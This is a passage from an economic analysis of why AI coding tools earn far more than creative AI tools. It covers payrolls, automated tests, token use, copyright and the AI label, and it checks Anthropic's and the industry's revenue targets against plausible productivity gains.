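The 5% are individual people, not customer companies. Wallstreetcn and SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) both describe them as users of the plan, and the amounts make sense only if they are individuals. A heavy user's bill is at most $18,000 a year, whereas about 11,900 customers each spent more than $100,000 over twelve months, so the top 5% of companies must spend far more than $18,000.

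SaaStr also gives a similar figure that does cover companies. Among firms that use Ramp, a provider of company cards, the top 1% spent a median of $9,568 per employee on AI in September, compared with $15.70 at the median firm.

The 20-fold gap overstates how lucrative coding is because it compares the heaviest coders with ordinary non-coders. The average Claude Code user costs only two to three times the $75.

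EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* notes that Anthropic has declined to build an image generator, so most of the non-coders are presumably office staff rather than artists. The coders also do other kinds of work. Anthropic found in a study of Claude Code sessions that people increasingly used it to analyse data and write documents.

The comparison is still useful because both groups buy from the same seller and their employers pay. Any difference between them must therefore come from the work or from how they use AI for it.

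### Larger payrolls

AI companies can charge more where their tools save employers more in wages, and American employers spend nearly four times as much on programmers as on creative workers. Programmers are also more likely to use the tools (80% against about half), which multiplies the gap by another 1.6. The estimated time saved per user is almost the same, at 11% for programmers and 12% for creative workers. Together, these figures make the value of the time saved about 5.5 times as large in coding.

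Coding tools earn six to 35 times as much as creative tools. Payrolls and adoption account for a factor of 5.5, which leaves a factor of 1.1 to 6.4 for the other explanations. If the lowest revenue estimate for coding and the highest for creative tools are right, payrolls and adoption explain nearly all of the difference.

But a large payroll doesn't produce revenue by itself. American knowledge workers are paid about $6.5 trillion a year, 19 times what developers are paid, yet code brings Anthropic somewhere between a quarter and three-fifths of its revenue. Lawyers and accountants cost a lot per hour too. Pay limits what a seller can charge, but it doesn't explain why sellers get closer to that limit with programmers.

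### Tests that run themselves

Because a coding agent tests its own work, the programmer only has to look at a version that passed. No program can reliably test whether a chorus is moving, so a person has to listen to every attempt.

Suppose one attempt in five is good and a person needs three minutes to check each one. Without tests, that person checks five attempts on average to find a good one, which takes 15 minutes. If tests catch 90% of the bad attempts, only 0.4 bad ones get through for every good one, and checking takes 4.2 minutes. The general formula is

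T = c × [1 + (1 − p)(1 − d)/p]

where T is the checking time per good result, c is the time to check one attempt, p is the chance that an attempt is good, and d is the share of bad attempts that the tests catch. It assumes that tests never reject good work.

Tests also help AI companies train their models, because a computer can automatically reward a model for code that passes, millions of times over. Training a model to write stories requires human judges or another model that imitates them.

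Anthropic's study offers some support. Over seven months, the share of Claude Code sessions spent debugging fell by nearly half, and people more often handed over whole jobs, including running and deploying the code. Both changes would fit with agents finding more of their own mistakes, though better models would also have made fewer mistakes to begin with.

The same study found that sessions succeeded more often when the person knew more about the subject. The difference between intermediate and expert users was modest, but there should be none if tests could do the checking. Tests cover only what somebody thought to specify, and METR's open-source programmers had to correct AI code to meet standards that were partly matters of taste.

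Some creative work is also very quick to check. If a designer can judge a picture in five seconds and only one in 20 is good, finding a good one takes 100 seconds on average, less than a three-minute code review. Songs take longer to judge and novels take hours, so the argument about checking time is strongest for long works and weakest for illustration. Advertisers can also test their work by running two versions and counting the clicks.

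Tests save the most time when the AI often gets things wrong, so they will matter less as models improve. If four attempts in five were good, checking would take 3.75 minutes without tests and about 3.1 minutes with them.

### What an agent session uses

An agent resends the conversation at every step, so its token use grows much faster than the length of the job. In a session that starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code and runs for 50 steps, each adding 2,000 tokens, the model reads 3.45 million tokens, of which only 118,000 are new. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, the session costs about $4.60 if repeated text is billed at a tenth of the normal rate and the agent writes 25,000 tokens.

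A 1,500-word story is about 2,000 tokens and costs 8 cents to write. A 90,000-word novel would cost $4.80 to write once, about as much as that one coding session. Novelists rewrite, but they would need a great many drafts to spend as much as a programmer who runs several sessions a day.

Programmers also use the tool heavily. Claude Code users average 20 hours a week, according to Anthropic's study. At the average bill of $150 to $250 a month, the tool costs $1.70 to $2.90 an hour, while a developer costs an American employer nearly $100 an hour.

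Sellers have changed their prices to profit from this. Gizmodo's *Anthropic is jacking up the price for power users* reports that Anthropic replaced Claude Enterprise's flat fee of up to $200 per user per month with a $20 seat fee plus a charge for use. On those terms, $20 of the non-coders' $75 pays for the seat, and they use less than $55 of tokens. The heaviest coders use up to $1,480 of tokens, about 27 times as much.

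High token use adds to costs as well as revenue. For example, making ten Sora clips cost about as much in computing as the average developer's day with Claude Code. Few people would pay that much for clips they made for fun.

Heavy use doesn't prove that companies get their money's worth either. SemiAnalysis' *Tokenbudgeting* reports that a Meta employee built a dashboard ranking the company's 250 heaviest AI users. Staff used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and some had agents do research for hours just to climb the ranking. The top user used about 280 billion tokens, which would cost $224,000 even at a tenth of Fable 5.2's price for reading. SemiAnalysis also reports that Uber spent its annual budget for Claude Code and Codex in four months. Companies have since started setting token budgets, which suggests that some of the early spending was wasted.

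### More software, but no more hours in the day

Software has to fit a company's own records, products and rules, so a program written for one company is often no use to another. By contrast, millions of people can listen to the same recording of a song, and copying it costs almost nothing.

In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen described how a few people can serve a whole market and take most of the income when copies are nearly free and audiences even slightly prefer the better performer. Making an ordinary song more cheaply adds little value in such a market, because production cost wasn't what kept the song from being a hit.

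Listening time is limited too. Deezer receives enough AI-generated tracks in one day to fill six months of nonstop listening, assuming three minutes each. Streaming services pay musicians from a pool that depends on subscriptions and advertising, so doubling the number of songs mostly splits the same money among more songs.

Software demand has limits as well. In Ramp's data, AI spending per employee at the top 1% of firms fell 13% between July and August and recovered most of that in September. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, attributes the slowdown mainly to falling prices for top models. If so, the heaviest users weren't adding work fast enough to make up for lower prices. Two months of data from a small group of firms isn't conclusive, and the median firm's spending was still rising.

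The limit on audiences doesn't apply to some creative demand. Suno's customers make songs mainly for themselves, and a shop that wants pictures of its own products can't use another shop's. When a stock-image site allowed AI-generated images, customers bought more. The limit applies mainly to music, fiction and films made for a large public, and much less to commissioned design, which accounts for most creative wages.

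### Who pays the bill

A company can compare the price of a tool with the pay of the person using it, while a hobbyist compares it with a film ticket or a streaming subscription. The best evidence that this difference matters is that few individuals pay for AI. According to Willison's *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, but only 50 million consumers (5.6%) paid for it. He argues that coding agents and similar products finally gave Anthropic and OpenAI something customers would pay a lot for.

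Anthropic's accounts show a similar pattern, with subscriptions, including team and enterprise plans, supplying about 20% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Wallstreetcn reports that the company counts the computing used by free users as a sales and marketing expense because it hopes they will persuade their employers to buy. Its net revenue retention was about 900% in September, meaning that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Anthropic excludes individual subscribers from that calculation because a fixed fee can't grow with use.

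But employers' budgets alone don't explain why coding earns more. Employers also pay for the non-coders on Claude Enterprise, who average under $75 a month. Companies can also decide to spend less, and Axios has reported a backlash against AI bills. Individuals pay for coding too. Anthropic (2026) said that enterprise use supplied over half of Claude Code's $2.5 billion run-rate in February, so small businesses and people paying for themselves may have contributed a large share.

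### Copyright

Copyright affects a song more than a payroll program, because the song's income depends on stopping other people from copying it. In the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published in January 2025, the US Copyright Office concluded that copyright protects human expression, and that writing a prompt doesn't give a person enough control over the result to count as its author. People can still own text or images they made themselves, and the way they arranged or altered what the AI produced.

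The Office had already applied this to Jason Allen's *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture that won a prize at the Colorado State Fair. Allen said he had used at least 624 prompts. In 2023 the Office refused to register the picture because he wouldn't give up his claim to the parts that an AI had generated.

The same rule covers computer code, but software companies rely on copyright less than record labels, which have to release their recordings to the public. A software company can keep its source code secret, run the program on its own servers and charge for the service.

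The copyright rule probably deters fewer professionals than it seems to. Most online creators in Adobe's survey said AI output needs real editing, and copyright can protect what a person adds through that editing. An advertisement that runs for six weeks also hardly needs protection.

Lawsuits over training data are a bigger expense, and they hurt small sellers of creative tools more. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 books, to settle a case over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Judge William Alsup had ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use (copying that the law allows without permission) but that keeping a library of pirated ones was not. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic earns $1.5 billion in about eight days, while Suno, with revenue of $300 million a year, would need five years.

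In a similar case against Meta, another judge, Vince Chhabria, ruled for the company but warned that AI could flood a market with works that compete with the originals, and that this could often make training unlawful. That argument is a bigger threat to song generators than to coding agents, because customers rarely sell an agent's code in competition with the code it was trained on. A group of programmers also sued GitHub over Copilot in 2022, but the court dismissed most of their claims.

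Licences can also make a creative product worse. When Universal Music settled with the song generator Udio in October 2025, Udio stopped users from downloading the songs they had made. In 2024, HarperCollins offered authors a deal that paid $5,000 per book for three years of use in AI training, with half going to the author. A company licensing hundreds of thousands of books on those terms would owe billions of dollars.

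None of this has stopped creative tools from growing. Suno reached its $300 million while record companies were suing it. Legal risk probably lowers profits and keeps some large media companies from buying, but I expect it explains only a small part of a gap this wide.

### Audiences and the AI label

People often care who made the art they buy, but not who made their invoicing software. In *Humans versus AI* (2023), Bellaiche and colleagues showed people AI-generated pictures, randomly labelled as made by a human or by AI. People rated the pictures with the human label higher for beauty, depth and worth.

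Porter and Machery (2024) found something similar in *AI-Generated Poetry Is Indistinguishable from Human-Written Poetry and Is Rated More Favorably*. Readers guessed whether a poem was by a famous poet or by ChatGPT and were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. They liked the AI poems better, but rated poems lower when told that an AI had written them.

Labeling work as AI-made does less harm in advertising. In *Human Favoritism, Not AI Aversion* (2023), Zhang and Gosline had people rate advertising copy written by professionals and by AI. Telling them who wrote it raised their opinion of the human work but didn't lower their opinion of the AI's. Buyers of advertising also care mostly about sales.

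Participants pay nothing to rate work in an experiment, so their ratings are weak evidence of what they would spend. If sellers don't have to label AI-made work, dislike of AI will reduce their revenue only when audiences find out AI was used.

### The case for creative work

People use ChatGPT far more for writing than for coding. Gizmodo reports that, in a study by OpenAI's economists and the Harvard economist David Deming, writing made up 40% of work-related ChatGPT messages in June 2025, while programming made up 4.2% of all messages. Writing is far ahead whether the comparison uses work-related messages or all messages.

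More recent figures show image use catching up. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* reports that messages about making, analysing or finding images and other media had reached 7.8% of the total since a new image generator came out in April 2026. This was the fastest-growing use, though still less common than practical guidance, writing and looking for information. At ChatGPT's 2025 volume of 2.5 billion messages a day, that share would be nearly 200 million.

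These counts leave out much of the paid coding. OpenAI says its usage data, which run to September 2026, exclude business accounts and Codex and so probably understate technical use. Claude has a different mix, with coding making up 35% of use on the Claude.ai website in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*, and coding was moving to the service that charges by the token. EMARKETER expects 5.4% of American internet users to use Claude weekly in 2026, against 30% for ChatGPT, so Claude's figures are weak evidence of what the public wants.

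Much of the writing is emails and reports, not creative work, and United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* notes that people mostly ask for help editing their own text. Still, some of what consumers pay for chatbots is for writing and pictures, and the count of specialist tools misses it. Fifty million subscribers at $20 a month would pay $12 billion a year. If a third of that, a generous share, were for creative uses, creative revenue would rise from $2–4 billion to about $6–8 billion. Coding would still earn three to 12 times as much.

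Consumer spending also isn't tied to artists' wages. Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated that Americans got at least $97 billion of benefit from generative AI in 2024 beyond what they paid for it. AI companies could collect some of that through advertising, which OpenAI began testing in ChatGPT in early 2026. OpenAI could then earn money from a free user who makes birthday cards. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, found no plan for advertising in Anthropic's filing.

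Corporate budgets are large too. WPP Media, part of the advertising group WPP, put worldwide advertising revenue at $1.14 trillion in 2025, close to the estimated cost of all the world's programmers. But most of it pays for space on screens and pages, which AI doesn't make cheaper. If a tenth went on making the advertisements, AI saved 12% of that and AI sellers kept a fifth of the saving, they would earn about $2.7 billion a year, some of which the creative wage estimate already includes. Film, television and games are a better prospect because they have big budgets for production itself, but few studios yet use AI for much of the finished work.

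### Telling the reasons apart

The Claude Enterprise comparison shows a gap between coders and other office workers, even though both groups have company budgets and neither sells its work to an audience that might object to AI or needs a copyright in it. Differences in budgets, audiences and copyright therefore can't explain that gap. They may still help explain why art earns less than office work, but they can't fully explain why coding earns more than art.

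The difference in payrolls is the only reason coding earns more than creative work that can be measured. It accounts for a factor of nearly four, and would even if creative tools worked as well as coding tools.

Nobody can yet say how much of the rest comes from tests and how much from token use, because tests also increase token use. An agent can work unattended for an hour largely because it can check its progress, and it uses tokens throughout that hour. Sora used a great deal of computing with no such check and lost money, but it also sold mostly to hobbyists, so its failure doesn't show which matters more.

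Claude Cowork, which Anthropic released as a preview in January 2026, should provide better evidence of why coding earns more. It is an agent for office work that hides the code from its users. According to the filing, as quoted by Rijo, its adoption "outpaced the adoption Claude Code achieved at the equivalent point". Its users have the same kind of agent as programmers, but fewer of their tasks come with tests. If their bills rise towards those of programmers, long-running agents were the main reason that coding earned more, and a similar product for designers or film editors might do well. If their bills stay low after a year or two, the ability to check the work probably matters more, which would be bad for companies that sell tools for music and fiction.

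## Test the market sizes against the gains

The test also works in reverse. Pick a revenue target, decide what share of the value sellers can keep, and work out how much time AI would have to save. If programmers could plausibly save that much, the target passes. The chain from wages to revenue rearranges to

time saving needed = target revenue / (captured share × share of workers using AI × wage bill)

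### Anthropic's sales target, worked backwards

Anthropic reportedly aims for nearly $200 billion a year in sales. If all of that came from programming and Anthropic kept 25% of the value it created, it would have to create $800 billion of value a year. That would be 27% of a $3 trillion wage bill for everyone who writes code, or 53% of a $1.5 trillion one, assuming they all used AI.

A 27% time saving means 36% more output, and a 53% saving means 114% more. The 27% saving is close to the high estimate for finished software, which is 29%. No company-wide roll-out has shown AI to cause a saving as large as 53%.

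The right wage bill depends on who counts as a programmer. Professional developers worldwide cost about $1.25 trillion a year, which would raise the required saving to 64%. If only 80% of them use AI, those users must save 80% of their time, or produce five times as much. Some of the value could come from buyers ordering more software because it is cheaper. With a demand elasticity of 1, this lowers the required time saving from 80% to 61%, which is still unachievable. The $3 trillion figure makes sense only if it includes the coding that scientists, analysts and engineers do.

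The calculation is also generous because it assumes Anthropic receives all spending on AI coding. If Anthropic had 55% of the market, total spending would have to reach $364 billion, and the required saving on $3 trillion would rise from 27% to 48%.

### All the targets

The next table estimates what sellers would earn if they kept 20% of the value. It assumes that 80% of people who write code use AI, with low, middle and high savings of 5%, 11% and 29% for finished software. For creative work, it assumes that half the workers use AI, with savings of 5%, 12% and 29%.

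| Work | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional programmers, $1.25 trillion wage bill | $10bn | $23bn | $66bn |
| All coding labour, $3 trillion wage bill | $25bn | $56bn | $159bn |
| Creative work, $0.33 trillion wage bill | $2bn | $4bn | $11bn |

Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated that companies are spending $34 billion a year on AI coding tools (Rojas, 2026, *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*). Claude Code and Codex account for $24 billion of that, up from about $1 billion a year earlier. The estimate is an annual rate as of September (岳, 2026, *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*). It is towards the lower end of the $25 billion to $70 billion range for the four big sellers, partly because it leaves out individuals who buy the tools themselves.

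The percentages below show how much of each target the revenue from all coding labour would cover.

| Target | Amount | Coding, low | Coding, middle | Coding, high | Creative, middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' spending on AI coding now | $34bn | 72% | 164% | 469% | – |
| AI revenue now, whole industry | $175bn | 14% | 32% | 91% | 2% |
| Anthropic's reported sales aim | $200bn | 12% | 28% | 80% | 2% |
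| Revenue to repay AI infrastructure, low | $650bn | 4% | 9% | 25% | 0.7% |
| Anthropic's listing price, in ten years | $0.9tn | 3% | 6% | 18% | 0.5% |
| Revenue to repay AI infrastructure, high | $2tn | 1% | 3% | 8% | 0.2% |
| Output of all programmers | $3tn | 0.8% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Value of AI companies, in ten years | $5tn | 0.5% | 1% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Market size Anthropic reportedly planned to quote | $30tn | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.01% |

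Current coding revenue of $34 billion passes the test. If sellers capture 20% of the value their tools create, that revenue requires $170 billion of value. Users would have to save about 7% of their time if all coding labour counts, or 16% if only professional labour does. The middle estimate of 11% lies between the two.

The gains justify the $200 billion target only under strong assumptions. Even if Anthropic won the entire coding market at the high estimate, coding would cover only 80% of the target. Anthropic now earns between a quarter and three-fifths of its revenue from code. If the share were 40%, Anthropic would need $80 billion from coding, which is half of what all sellers would earn at the high estimate, and $120 billion from other work.

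Coding alone can't repay the infrastructure unless every favourable assumption holds at once. If sellers keep 20% of the value, $650 billion of revenue requires $3.25 trillion of value, more than the entire cost of coding labour. Revenue comes to $657 billion if coding labour instead costs $3.9 trillion, AI halves the time, every extra pull request is worth as much as the old ones and sellers keep a third of the value.

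The gains can't support a $30 trillion market under generous assumptions. Even if sellers kept 25% of the value AI creates, AI would have to create $120 trillion of value, about the world's yearly output. If AI did all knowledge work and sellers collected all the wages, they would earn only $24 trillion.

Creative work doesn't rescue any of these targets. Its high estimate, $11 billion, is less than 2% of the lower infrastructure figure.

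### The assumption that matters most

Each row of this table changes one assumption and leaves the others at their middle values. The starting point is $23 billion of revenue from professional programmers.

| Assumption | Range | Coding revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Time saving | 5% to 29% | $10bn to $66bn |
| Captured share | 10% to 33% | $12bn to $39bn |
| Wage bill | $1.25tn to $3.9tn | $23bn to $73bn |
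| Share of programmers using AI | 60% to 100% | $17bn to $29bn |
| Demand elasticity | 0.5 to 2 | $23bn to $24bn |

The time saving affects revenue most, with the high estimate producing more than six times as much as the low one. Varying the wage bill or the captured share changes revenue about threefold. Much of the uncertainty about the time saving comes from not knowing how much measured output reaches finished software. Counting every extra pull request in full would raise the middle estimate of the time saving from 11% to 20% and revenue from $23 billion to $44 billion.

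Whether the targets above $200 billion are justified depends mainly on how much AI speeds up work outside coding. Knowledge workers worldwide cost about $24 trillion a year, eight times as much as all coding labour.

### What could fill the gap

Suppose the AI industry needs $650 billion in revenue and coding supplies $56 billion, the middle estimate. If the other $594 billion had to come from office work, and sellers kept 20% of the value they created, they would have to create about $3 trillion of value. That is 14% of the $21 trillion cost of knowledge workers, excluding coding.

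Suh and Oh surveyed Korean workers and found that those who used AI weekly saved 3.8% of their time, while the workforce as a whole saved 1.4%. If office workers saved 1.4%, sellers would earn about $59 billion from office work. If every office worker saved 3.8%, sellers would earn $160 billion, or about $216 billion including coding. That is enough to explain the industry's present revenue but only a third of $650 billion. The survey covered all kinds of workers, so office staff probably save more than the average, but they would have to save nearly four times as much as the weekly users did for the total to reach $650 billion.

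Menlo estimates that companies spend $25 billion a year on general chatbots for staff. That spending tripled in a year, while spending on coding grew 7.7-fold. Agents that do office tasks could speed up spending on office work, because longer tasks cost more under token billing. Rijo reports that in September 2026 Anthropic began merging Claude Cowork, its office agent, into its main Claude app, so a user can ask a question and then hand over a long task in the same conversation.

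Those bills would have to grow a lot. Staff on Claude's company plan who don't use Claude Code cost under $75 a month each on average, and at that price sellers would need at least 660 million paying office workers to earn $594 billion a year. At $250 a month, the top of Claude Code's average range, they would need about 200 million.

OpenAI's agents for coding and office work, Codex and ChatGPT Work, grew from six million users in July to about 20 million in late August, according to a column on the Chinese news site DoNews. The user count doesn't measure how many hours people saved or separate programmers from office workers.

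Large companies are adopting agents faster than small ones. In an August 2026 McKinsey survey, 40% of respondents at large organisations said they were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share at smaller organisations stayed at 22% (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). IDC's *AI Is Ready. Enterprises Are Not. Vendors Need to Fix It* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of organisations use AI in live work, but most haven't got far beyond isolated uses. This could mean that AI use has room to grow, or that the remaining jobs are harder to hand over.

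Moving into office work also brings AI companies into competition with their own customers, which can cost them existing revenue. When Anthropic released Claude for Legal, which reviews contracts, the contract-review company Spellbook moved much of its spending on models from Anthropic to OpenAI, according to Sacra.

Science is a smaller potential market for now. Sacra describes a project in which about 950 Claude agents used 210 million tokens in 21 hours to search biological data. At Claude Fable 5.1's list price of $10 per million input tokens, that comes to about $2,100. A useful drug target would be worth far more, but the seller would still get only the price of the tokens. Anthropic hasn't disclosed any significant revenue from scientific research.

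Consumer subscriptions don't depend on wages. ChatGPT passed 100 million paying users in December 2026, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). If they all paid $20 a month, they would bring in $24 billion a year. Sacra puts ChatGPT's weekly audience at more than a billion, so about one user in ten pays. If all billion paid the same price, the total would be $240 billion a year, but many of them live in countries where $20 is a lot of money.

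Huxiu reports that OpenAI's advertising revenue has risen from an annual rate of $2 billion to $3 billion, about 6% of its total. That revenue would have to grow 38-fold to reach a tenth of the world's advertising spending. This is possible, since advertising supports very large companies, but OpenAI would have to take the money from rivals that already know a great deal about what their users want to buy.

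In the most ambitious case, AI does whole jobs. If the price of a job falls far enough, buyers may order so many more that AI sellers earn more than the workers used to. Suppose an agent does a $100 job for $20, with no human help. If the elasticity of demand stays at 1.5, buyers order 11 times as many jobs and spend 2.2 times the old wage bill, all of it on AI. If the elasticity is 0.5, they spend 45% of the old wage bill.

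Evidence on elasticity is limited. According to Wallstreetcn, Ramp's data show that AI use is still rising fast while spending has at best stayed flat, mostly because cheap open-weight models have lowered the average price of a token. Flat spending at falling prices suggests a price elasticity of about 1. That estimate is for short-run demand for tokens, and demand for finished work could respond quite differently.

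Competition would probably stop sellers from keeping the $20 price. American companies paid an average of $0.13 per million tokens for open models and about $0.70 for closed ones in the year to September, according to 岳. Open models accounted for 19% of their tokens but 4% of their spending.

Spending from outside software budgets could also mean that AI has begun to replace workers. SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026) reports Menlo's finding that only 22% of companies' AI spending came out of software budgets. Some of the remaining $138 billion or so may have replaced wages or payments to outside contractors. But companies also set aside new money for AI, which doesn't show that an agent has taken over anyone's job.

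### Slower growth in late 2026

Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. It added $6.8 billion in the second quarter but only $5.4 billion in the third. Blodget (2026) had spotted the slowdown from early figures in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*. According to Wallstreetcn, the financial blog ZeroHedge estimated that monthly growth fell from about 33% in the first seven months to between 3.4% and 6.6% in August and September.

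Growth then picked up. Anthropic's run-rate revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). It had grown by an average of 7.6% a month from $65 billion at the end of July, so growth must have been faster in October than in the previous two months. Mowshowitz had expected a recovery. He blamed the weak quarter mainly on customers' dislike of several Claude models and on a strong new model from OpenAI, and also mentioned claims that summer is a slow season.

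The slowdown is strong evidence against forecasts that extend the growth of early 2026, but weak evidence about productivity, because revenue is price times use and Anthropic cut its prices. If a customer pays the same bill for twice as many useful tokens, the customer gains more than before and the seller captures a smaller share of the gain.

OpenAI's problem looks worse. Its revenue run-rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's target, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). The data firm TickerTrends estimates a higher level, $56 billion, but also found that growth had stalled, at 1.9% between 2 October and 25 November (*TickerTrends Tracked a Slowdown in OpenAI’s ARR Growth*, 2026).

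Both figures are hard to reconcile with the September report that OpenAI was nearing $70 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.7 times OpenAI's, according to Huxiu, so OpenAI earned about $10 billion that quarter, a pace of $40 billion a year. The $70 billion may have been a target, since Huxiu reports that OpenAI expected to reach it by the end of the year. If code makes up a little over a third of OpenAI's revenue, its coding revenue is at most about $18 billion a year, rather than the $25 billion implied by the $70 billion figure.

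The stall may reflect one disappointing model more than weak demand for AI. GPT-6.2 received 5.9% of spending on model access, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same point after its release, according to Huxiu. Customers who dislike one company's model can switch to another's, so a single company's revenue is a poor measure of how useful AI is. OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the last reported quarter (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*), so it spent more than two dollars for every dollar it took in. That loss reflects its costs more than the value its customers get.

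You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, measure the two companies' combined growth, which removes most of the effect of customers switching between them. They put the combined run-rate at $105 billion in August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. At the end of October it was about $131 billion. Growth has slowed from nearly 20% a month to about 8%, which would still double revenue in a little over nine months. But customers leaving for Google or an open model can still affect the total, and the two companies count revenue differently.

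Anthropic's share price is the least useful of these signs. The shares fell below the $83 offer price within a week of listing, as Thomas Terrats reported in Fortune, and by 4 December they were trading 45% above it, according to Forlini. By Damodaran's method, that rise increases the revenue Anthropic needs in ten years from about $0.9 trillion to about $1.3 trillion. Nothing learned in those two weeks could have made programmers' future gains 45% more valuable. The price shows how much investors expect, though, and a high price may affect what Anthropic can sell later because cheap capital helps it pay for computing.

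### Common mistakes

When someone mistakes a market size for a forecast, the usual sign is a figure with no date, price or market share. Nolan recalls that Uber claimed a $6 trillion market in 2019. Its revenue in 2024 was about $44 billion, less than 1% of that.

**Adding up AI companies' revenue can count the same dollar twice.** Suppose a company pays Cursor $100, Cursor spends $60 of it on Claude through a cloud marketplace, and the cloud company keeps $10. Cursor, Anthropic and the cloud company can report $170 of revenue between them, although the customer paid $100. Anthropic counts the full $60, but OpenAI would count only the $50 left after the marketplace's cut, according to Wallstreetcn's account of a Goldman Sachs note. An industry total that exceeds what final customers paid has counted some money more than once. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* lists four figures for the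 2025 AI market, from $37 billion to $1.478 trillion. The largest is about 40 times the smallest because each one counts something different.

If every line of code were worth as much as before, Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code per person would equal a time saving of 87.5%. Across the world's professional programmers, that saving would be worth $1.1 trillion a year, over seven times the middle estimate of the value created. Such estimates usually use lines of code or commits and leave out releases.

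The mistake of applying a gain to all working time usually comes from multiplying a percentage from a trial of single tasks by a whole occupation's wages. The 56% saving in the early Copilot exercise would be worth about $700 billion if applied to the entire $1.25 trillion wage bill. If coding takes 30% of the week, the saving is worth about $210 billion, and even that assumes all coding is like writing a small web server.

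**Taking buyers' spending as proof of value.** An estimate of AI's value makes this mistake if it counts only what buyers spent. 岳 reports Menlo's calculation that AI earns $1.70 for every dollar spent on developing models, which treats companies' spending on AI as the return. That spending is a cost to the companies, and much of it pays for running the models. PYMNTS's *The Enterprise AI Payback Curve* found large firms raising their AI budgets despite a payback period of five to six years. An investment that takes five years to pay back returns 20 cents a year for each dollar, so counting the dollar as a year's value overstates the gain fivefold. Forrester adds that companies already struggle to work out AI's total cost.
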